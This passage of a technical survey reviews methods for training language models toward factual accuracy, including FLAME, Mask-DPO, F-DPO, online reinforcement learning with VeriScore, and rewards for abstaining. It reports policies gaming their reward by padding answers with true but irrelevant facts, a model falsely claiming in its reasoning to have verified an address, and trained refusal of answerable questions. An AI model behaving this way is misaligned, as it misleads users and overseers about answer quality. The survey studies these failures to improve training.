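
The consequences for FactTune-MC could be severe. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. The tuned versions produced 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as the base models. The paper's counts are inconsistent (Qwen3-8B goes from 50 such errors to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another), but each shows at least a tenfold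 increase. Chat formatting accounts for only part of the increase, because the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors when given the same bare prompts as the base models.

Resampling did not expose most of these errors. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each affected question, the tuned models repeated the false answer in 68.4% of cases. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. A wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 78% of the time in base models but 51% of the time in tuned models, which is almost the same as guessing. Ranking biographies by how much a tuned model's answers agree with each other would therefore give little information about which biography is more accurate.

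Models become overconfident partly because of how they are rewarded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which preference models favoured confident answers whether or not they were right, which trained the policy to sound sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Huang and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to the DPO loss, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities. Limiting that gap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO.

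Tian and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking every confidence sample from Llama-1-7B, a base model, even when training Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat's share of correct claims in biographies rose from 74.8% to 81.2%. Because the confidence scores don't have to come from the policy, a base model can still provide them after the policy's own confidence has become unreliable. This method still can't correct a falsehood that the base model generates consistently.

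### Better answers that teach the wrong lesson

A policy might learn facts it lacks by training on answers written with access to Wikipedia. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-2-7B in *FLAME*. They gave the pre-trained model retrieved passages to use while writing biographies, which made its answers much more accurate. They then trained the same model on those answers, without the passages.

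| Model | FactScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, reading retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FactScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with passages to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

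The last row has by far the worst result, although its preferred answers were the most accurate in the study. Those answers were written with passages and contained facts the model had never learned. Training could not supply such facts about new people, but it could teach the model to write as if it had just read about them, so the model invented the details. The labels were mostly right, but the policy learned a difference between the two sets of answers that was unrelated to truth, as can also happen when policies are trained on contrasting prompts.

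Ranking the model's own answers improved on supervised fine-tuning by only 3.7 points, far less than the 19 points that Tian and colleagues reported for Llama-2. The two studies tested models on different people and used different training settings. The 183 people in the FLAME study's test set included obscure figures, about whom a 7B model may produce few correct facts.

Lin and colleagues next trained Llama-2-70B on general instructions, where accuracy is only one of several aims. Their baseline used DPO with a judge that rated how well an answer followed the instruction. This judge rated long, detailed answers higher. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the baseline added 3.5 correct claims per biography and 8.2 incorrect ones.

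FLAME changes both stages. A model first decides whether each instruction needs a factual answer, so that a story about a pig going to the moon doesn't get a fact-check. For factual instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses the pre-trained model's own answers, and people's answers serve for the rest. DPO then combines the usual preference pairs with pairs ranked by a separate factuality score. With $F$ for the factuality score and $I$ for the instruction-following score, the second set contains

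$$y_{\text{true}}=\arg\max_y F(x,y),\qquad y_{\text{false}}=\arg\min_y F(x,y)$$

and keeps the pair only if $|I(x,y_{\text{true}})-I(x,y_{\text{false}})|\le 0.5$ on a five-point scale. That condition stops the factual pairs from teaching the policy to prefer unhelpful answers.

Training on the factual pairs alone raised the biography score from the baseline's 42.3 to 47.1, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the baseline on only 40.8% of general instructions. The full method scored 47.9, and GPT-4 preferred its model to the baseline on 51.2% of the instructions. It also produced more correct claims per biography than the baseline (25.9 compared with 24.6) and fewer incorrect ones (28.5 compared with 35.0), though more than half of its claims were still wrong.

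### Learning from single sentences

A preference label on a whole answer is a crude training signal because it treats the answer's true and false sentences alike. Suppose the preferred biography has four true sentences and one false one, and the rejected biography has two true and three false. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred text and lowers that of the whole rejected text, so three of the ten sentences move in the wrong direction.

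Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those three from the loss. An annotation model called ANAH-v2 marks each sentence as correct or hallucinated, and the answer with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. Write $C_w$ for the correct sentences in the preferred answer, $H_l$ for the hallucinated ones in the rejected answer, and $s_{<i}$ for the text before sentence $i$. The loss is

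$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i\in C_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}-\beta\sum_{j\in H_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}\right)\right]$$

In the example, four sentences from the preferred answer and three from the rejected one remain.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. They also tested it on biographies, which were not in the training data. "FactTune" is their own run of that method on the same model.

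| Model | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FactScore | Biographies, FactScore | Correct / incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

Mask-DPO improves by 28 points when scored by ANAH-v2, the program that also selected its training pairs. FactScore, which was not used in training, shows an improvement of 6 points on the same questions, and the mask's contribution falls from 9 points to 2. The scales aren't directly comparable, because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FactScore counts claims, but the independent measure supports a much more modest conclusion. On biographies, Mask-DPO removed half the incorrect claims but also more than a quarter of the correct ones.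 Its FactScore was barely higher than FactTune's, and it kept fewer correct claims.

The source of the answers mattered more than the mask. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote the pairs, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4%. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4%, ten points below the untrained model. Lin and colleagues had found the same with Wikipedia passages. Covering more topics with the same amount of data also helped, as one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

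Gu and colleagues argue that training changes what the model knows, not just which answers it tends to give. To support this, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. The untrained model reached 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, with no sign that the gap would close. However, ANAH-v2 both picked the best answers and scored them. A model that had learned to leave out doubtful sentences would also show a similar advantage, and the trained model's answers did contain about a quarter fewer sentences in total. A single answer from the trained model scored 70.7%, slightly below the 73.4% for the best of 16 from the untrained model.

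All these rankings are offline. Later work trains online with a checker called VeriScore.

### Correcting preferences for fluent errors

Many developers already have a large set of general preference pairs and would rather repair it than build a new one. An annotator may prefer a confident paragraph about Sydney to the single word "Canberra" when the question is about Australia's capital. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs with a method called F-DPO. Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then trains with

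$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(m-\lambda\,\Delta h\right)\right)\right],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\Delta h=h_l-h_w$. After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. In the second case the loss is ordinary DPO, so style and helpfulness still decide those pairs.

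The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100, which is very large. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair's weight in ordinary DPO falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time $m$ reaches 50. In F-DPO, the weight of a pair with $\Delta h=1$ falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Training therefore continues to update the model substantially on factual pairs long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped. The helpfulness scores show no sign of the collapse that can follow when DPO's weights are removed altogether.

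The data came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. To create more pairs with a clear factual difference, a language model rewrote some correct answers to contain two or three plausible errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of them with $\Delta h=1$. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and the table shows how often the score was below 5.

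| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven, though Gemma-2-2B did best with neither method. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with standard DPO. The swap alone reduced it to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%.

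The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, using a broad definition of factuality. Its labelling instructions were to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. In one published example, a user asked for help breaking into an encrypted system. The judge gave an answer that helped 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and gave a refusal 9. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from more refusals or fuller answers.

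On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, most of the improvement disappeared. Compared with the untrained models, F-DPO lowered the rate for four models and raised it for three, mostly by about a percentage point or less. There was little room to improve, since the judge put Qwen3-8B's rate before training at 1.7% on these prompts, compared with 42.4% on the Skywork ones. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gives better evidence because its multiple-choice version has an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

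## Online reinforcement learning for long factual answers

FactTune, FLAME and Mask-DPO all train offline. Online training is practical only if a fact-checker can check answers as fast as the policy writes them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) made online training work for answers several paragraphs long. Their policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to write out its reasoning and then answer questions such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" from memory, while a separate program searched the web to check each answer.

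### More unsupported claims from reasoning models

The research started from a problem with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer. Reinforcement learning for these models has mainly used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of factual questions. In the table, "precision" means factual precision, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's.

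| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise, and R1 also made fewer supported claims. GPT-4o still preferred their answers, so its preferences do not reliably indicate whether an answer is true.

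Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a similar gap on short questions. On TruthfulQA, 45.2% of R1's answers and 53.0% of V3's were truthful. On HaluEval, where a model picks the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. They read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a mistaken step in R1's reasoning.

One exception is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. Some of the worst scores may also have causes other than factual errors. A 7B model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing would give about 50%, so it may often have failed to make a usable choice. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the comparisons don't show how current reasoning models behave.

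### A checker fast enough for training

Chen and colleagues based their reward on VeriScore, an existing program for checking long answers. A language model extracts the checkable claims, Google Search finds evidence for each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. FactScore, by contrast, uses only Wikipedia as its source of evidence. The original VeriScore processes an answer sentence by sentence, which takes about two minutes. Chen and colleagues cut the average time to less than five seconds by sending all of an answer's sentences to the model in one batch and all of the extracted claims in another, and by running the searches in parallel.

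Online training has to wait for these scores. One pass over 3,920 questions with four answers to each produces 15,680 answers. Checking them one after another would take about 22 days at two minutes each, or about 22 hours at five seconds each. The faster version still needed 32 GPUs to run eight copies of a 70B Llama model for checking, compared with 40 GPUs for training the policy and generating its answers.

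Another language model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 questions in the style of real users' requests and existing factual test questions. One was about how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. The researchers used about 3,000 of the questions for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for reinforcement learning. Before this fine-tuning, the model being trained wrote ten answers to each of the 3,000 questions, with reasoning. It then learned to imitate the answer with the highest precision.

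### A reward with three terms

Let $F$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $T$ the total number of claims. The reward is

$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1 instead. The checker and the judge receive only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

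For an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, the first term is 30/41, or 0.73. The second is $0.01\times\log 31$, or 0.03. If the judge prefers the answer, the third term adds 0.10, for a total of about 0.87. If the judge doesn't prefer it, the reward falls by as much as it would if about four fewer of the 40 claims were supported.

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also rewards detail. When every claim in an answer is supported, the first term is 0.50 for one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for 50. Plain precision would be 1 in all three cases.

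The formula also determines how sure the policy should be before it adds a claim. Suppose the answer above gets one more claim, which has a probability $q$ of being supported. The first term rises on average if

$$\frac{30+q}{42}>\frac{30}{41}$$

that is, if $q$ is above 73%. Including the detail term lowers this break-even point to 72% with $\lambda=0.01$ and to 65% with $\lambda=0.1$. The policy therefore gains from adding any statement it is nearly certain of, even if the statement has nothing to do with the question. Only the judge can penalise that.

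The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, without further training. In response to a single prompt, it writes its own answer and then judges whether the policy's answer is better. The researchers used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the judge's verdict has the same weight in every group.

### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives averages over the six collections of questions. To obtain the win rate, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. For DPO, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the two answers were similar in length.

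| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then online GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Online training cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and added more than five supported ones. This main model used $\lambda=0$, so its reward had no separate detail term. Any incentive to write more came from the 1 in the denominator and from the judge.

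DPO reached almost the same precision, but its win rate was much lower when GPT-4o judged the answers. Part of this difference comes from the reward rather than from online training, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs without the relevance judge. In a separate run, they trained online with the precision term alone and got a win rate of 43.5%. The closest comparison between online and offline training is therefore 43.5% against DPO's 37.8%, and the relevance term accounts for roughly two thirds of the full gap. An offline method can also take helpfulness into account, as FLAME did.

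The gain varied between benchmarks. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. This was the largest increase in supported claims on any of the six benchmarks, but Factory-Hard was also the only one where the trained model's win rate against the original, as judged by GPT-4o, was below 50%, at 47.1%. Some of the extra claims may have been true but not relevant to the question.

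Answers about Bellevue Hospital illustrate the change. The original model's answer named a founder, gave an exact founding date in 1738, and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model's answer gave 1736 as the year the hospital opened as an almshouse, left out the founder and the psychiatrists, and added the street address. The model's reasoning included the claim that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before", although it had no search tool to verify it with. The reward did not penalise this claim because the checker's input did not include the reasoning.

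### True statements that don't answer the question

In early experiments, a policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that few details about his work were available. It said it could say more about immigration law, then listed many correct facts about it. The checker judged nearly all of these facts to be supported, so the answer scored well for both precision and detail even though it said almost nothing about Wildes.

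Chen and colleagues measured the effect by training with different combinations of the three terms.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
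| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found that the policy had padded them with true but less relevant general statements. This is reward hacking, even though the checker may have judged every claim correctly.

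The claim counts show the same pattern. Compared with precision alone, the answers gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones. About 95% of the extra claims were therefore supported, which is far above the policy's average and typical of easy, general facts. With the relevance term in place, increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so about 71% were supported, close to the average. The judge seems to have pushed the policy towards specific claims, which are harder to get right. However, the win rate of 45.7% shows that the judge's vote, with a weight of 0.1, did not fully offset the larger detail term.

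### Similar checkers in training and testing

The researchers evaluated their models with the original VeriScore, which extracts and verifies claims with different language models from those used in training. A good score is therefore less likely to mean that the policy only learned one model's quirks. But the original and the training version follow the same steps and rely on Google Search, so they can share errors, such as accepting a false claim because a web page repeats it. The win rate is a more independent check because GPT-4o was not used to compute the reward, but it measures helpfulness rather than truth.

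No people checked the answers. The paper calls human checking prohibitively expensive, citing an estimate of 4 dollars per answer, but checking 183 biographies from both the original and the trained model would have cost only about 1,500 dollars. The automatic checker had overstated FactTune's gain on medical questions, so the 23-point gain here could also be too high. All the trained models in the comparison reason before they answer, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributes.

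### Checking each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng reward the reasoning as well as the answer. They argue that scoring only the final answer encourages hallucination in three ways. Correct answers to hard questions are rare, so most updates leave the policy unchanged and an occasional one is large. The policy has to keep trying varied outputs to find those correct answers, and many of these outputs are false. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, every sample scores 0 and the reward provides no signal for improving it.

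Their method, FSPO, uses questions that come with a correct answer and the Wikipedia passages needed to find it. The classifier HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. A sentence gets $s_j=1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". The reward for an answer with $N$ reasoning sentences is

$$R(y)=R_{\text{answer}}(y)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j$$

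where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct and its four sentences score 1, 1, 0 and −1, the reward is 1.25.

Ordinary GRPO applies one advantage to every word of an answer. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for sentences whose score conflicts with it.

| Sentence | In an answer with advantage +1.2 | In an answer with advantage −0.8 |
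|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Neither | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Training therefore encourages a true sentence even when it leads to a wrong answer, and discourages a false one even when the answer is right. But changing only the sign has the odd side effect that training encourages supported sentences more strongly the worse their answer is compared with the rest of its group.

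Li and Ng trained on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% | 36.7% | 77.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FSPO | 41.1% | 67.1% | 86.2% | 68.3% |

Any training on 8,000 problems with an answer key would probably produce much of the improvement in mathematics. The comparison with GRPO, trained on the same data with only the answer reward, is more informative. During training, FSPO stayed ahead of GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500. It also beat a version that used the full reward without changing any signs. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 did not improve HaluEval results further. None of these benchmarks tests long answers.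 On HaluEval, both untrained models did no better than guessing, so some of the gain there may come from learning how to do the task.

Checking the reasoning does not always help. Wang and colleagues split the whole chain of thought into claims and had a language model judge verify each one. This improved answers about supplied documents but made answers to open questions worse. They suspect that the judge counted tentative guesses as false claims, even though the policy later corrected them. In their main experiments, the policy summarized its reasoning after finishing it, and the judge checked only that short summary.

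### One point only if every claim is supported

A judge can check claims without searching the web during training if someone has saved the search results beforehand. Wang and colleagues reward an answer about a document only when every claim in it passes, and they used the same rule for questions without a document. They started from trivia questions that come with saved search results and had a language model turn each one into a broader question that those results could answer. For example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal. Only the judge sees the saved results, not the policy. They kept only questions whose original version the model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard for the policy to learn from.

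On 100 FactScore biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Correct claims per answer therefore rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, and incorrect ones fell from about 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, whose questions the model already answered well, each answer lost about six correct claims and two incorrect ones. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked these answers with web search.

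The share of biographies with no false claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but refusals count toward that share. People who read the outputs found that the trained models refused about 30% of these requests. The researchers attribute this to the short questions in the same training data, where refusing earned a small reward. Another contributor may have been the judge's instructions, which exempt disclaimers from needing support. An answer of only "I don't know" therefore appears to pass the check and lose at most 0.2 for its lack of information. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, the same answer has $F=0$ and gets nothing from the first two terms.

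Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the all-or-nothing point with the share of supported claims. Precision improved slightly and the share of answers with no false claim changed little, so the choice between the two seems to matter less than the other parts of the reward.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a model scores higher on average by guessing. With 1 point for a correct answer, a model that is 30% sure of someone's birth year gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, attribute this explanation of hallucination to Kalai and colleagues (2025), who proposed penalising errors and giving "I don't know" zero or partial credit. If a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering gives a higher average score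 than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the threshold is 50%, and guessing the birth year scores $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ points on average, so the model should abstain. The TruthRL method (2025) trains models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

However, a policy in training may not settle at that threshold and can end up refusing to answer anything. In a GRPO group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earned 0 points or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, the most common groups influencing abstention were those with only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups push the policy towards abstaining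 before it has learned to answer more questions correctly. In one run, the policy soon abstained on every question, which left every advantage at zero and stopped the learning.

How far training shifts a policy depends on the model as well as the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical questions. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know". The second column of the table shows how sure a model should be before answering.

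| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Granite 2B: correct | Qwen 4B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model abstained, as expected, since a random guess is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering, while Qwen still answered more than half the questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite failed in the opposite way and never abstained after training. It had almost never written "I don't know" before training, so it rarely received the reward for doing so.

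KARL makes the reward depend on what the policy can currently do. If any answer in the group is correct, correct answers get 1 and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. To keep the policy from abstaining too early, the first stage of training scores answers to half the questions only as right or wrong. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of real search queries. The third row is Gao and colleagues' own run of TruthRL's reward.

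| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with KARL produces more correct answers than training with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. KARL treats a question as one the model can answer if any answer in the group is correct, which is a lenient test. If the policy has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer, in which case KARL penalises abstaining even though the policy usually gets the question wrong.

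Che and colleagues show that a policy can stop answering even questions it can answer correctly. They trained on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B's median probability of answering across 500 separate easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right on 94% to 97% of attempts. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so refusal had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. Their algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

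The KL penalty did not prevent this collapse. If $p$ is the probability of answering, the pull from the reward and the opposing pull from the KL penalty are both multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so both fade as $p$ approaches zero. The average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments covered short questions and one family of models, and the researchers chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. They note that TruthRL reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal, possibly because answering every question did not lose points on its training data.

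They propose that the model always answer during training and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r=\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

After training, the system shows "I don't know" whenever $c$ is below a chosen threshold. The weight $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving wrong answers on purpose and reporting 0. With $\alpha=2$, trying to answer correctly and reporting 0.3 earns 1.39 on average, more than the 1 it would earn by failing on purpose. In tests, accuracy and calibration improved together under this reward, although the confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, not from its written output.

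Nearly all of these methods judge correctness against a reference answer, which is usually unavailable for long answers. When writing a long answer, a model can also abstain on a single point by leaving out a doubtful claim. In the example with 30 supported claims out of 40, the precision term already sets a threshold for including a claim, since adding one raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 73%.

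## A model judging its own answers

Every judge described so far stays fixed during training, even when it starts as a copy of the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) updates the judge along with the policy. The same model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on those scores. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch of answers.

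### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pre-trained model from Meta, and Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people had written and ranked answers. They took 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers as examples of good replies. The dataset has no written evaluations to use as examples of good judging, so they fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 answers, had it write evaluations, and kept the 1,630 whose scores ranked the answers as people had. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, $M_1$.

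Under the judging prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. It earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. The fourth point is for a clear, comprehensive and well-organised reply written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer that fits the question and contains nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification and then the total score.

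The wording of this prompt mattered a great deal. A model without any judging examples ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with the five-point prompt, but only 26.6% with an older prompt that offered five quality levels. The second figure is far below 50%, probably because tied scores count as failures to match the human order.

In each round, the model writes four answers to every new prompt and scores each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, so averages of 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.67 would pair the first answer with the last. If all four averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. DPO then trains the model on the pairs. $M_1$ produced 3,964 pairs to train $M_2$, which produced 6,942 pairs to train $M_3$. The published "three iterations" therefore include only two rounds of training on the model's own scores.

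The experiment still used outside models. A fixed chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop each round. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when nothing outside the loop can detect that the answers are getting worse.

### Win rates, judging ability and length

GPT-4 compares a model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The last column of the table shows how often the model's scores put two answers in the same order as people did.

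| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without judging examples | – | – | 65.1% |
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, while the answers became 2.3 times as long. The win rates don't correct for length, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the gain. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found a growing advantage over the supervised model. The gains were uneven. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

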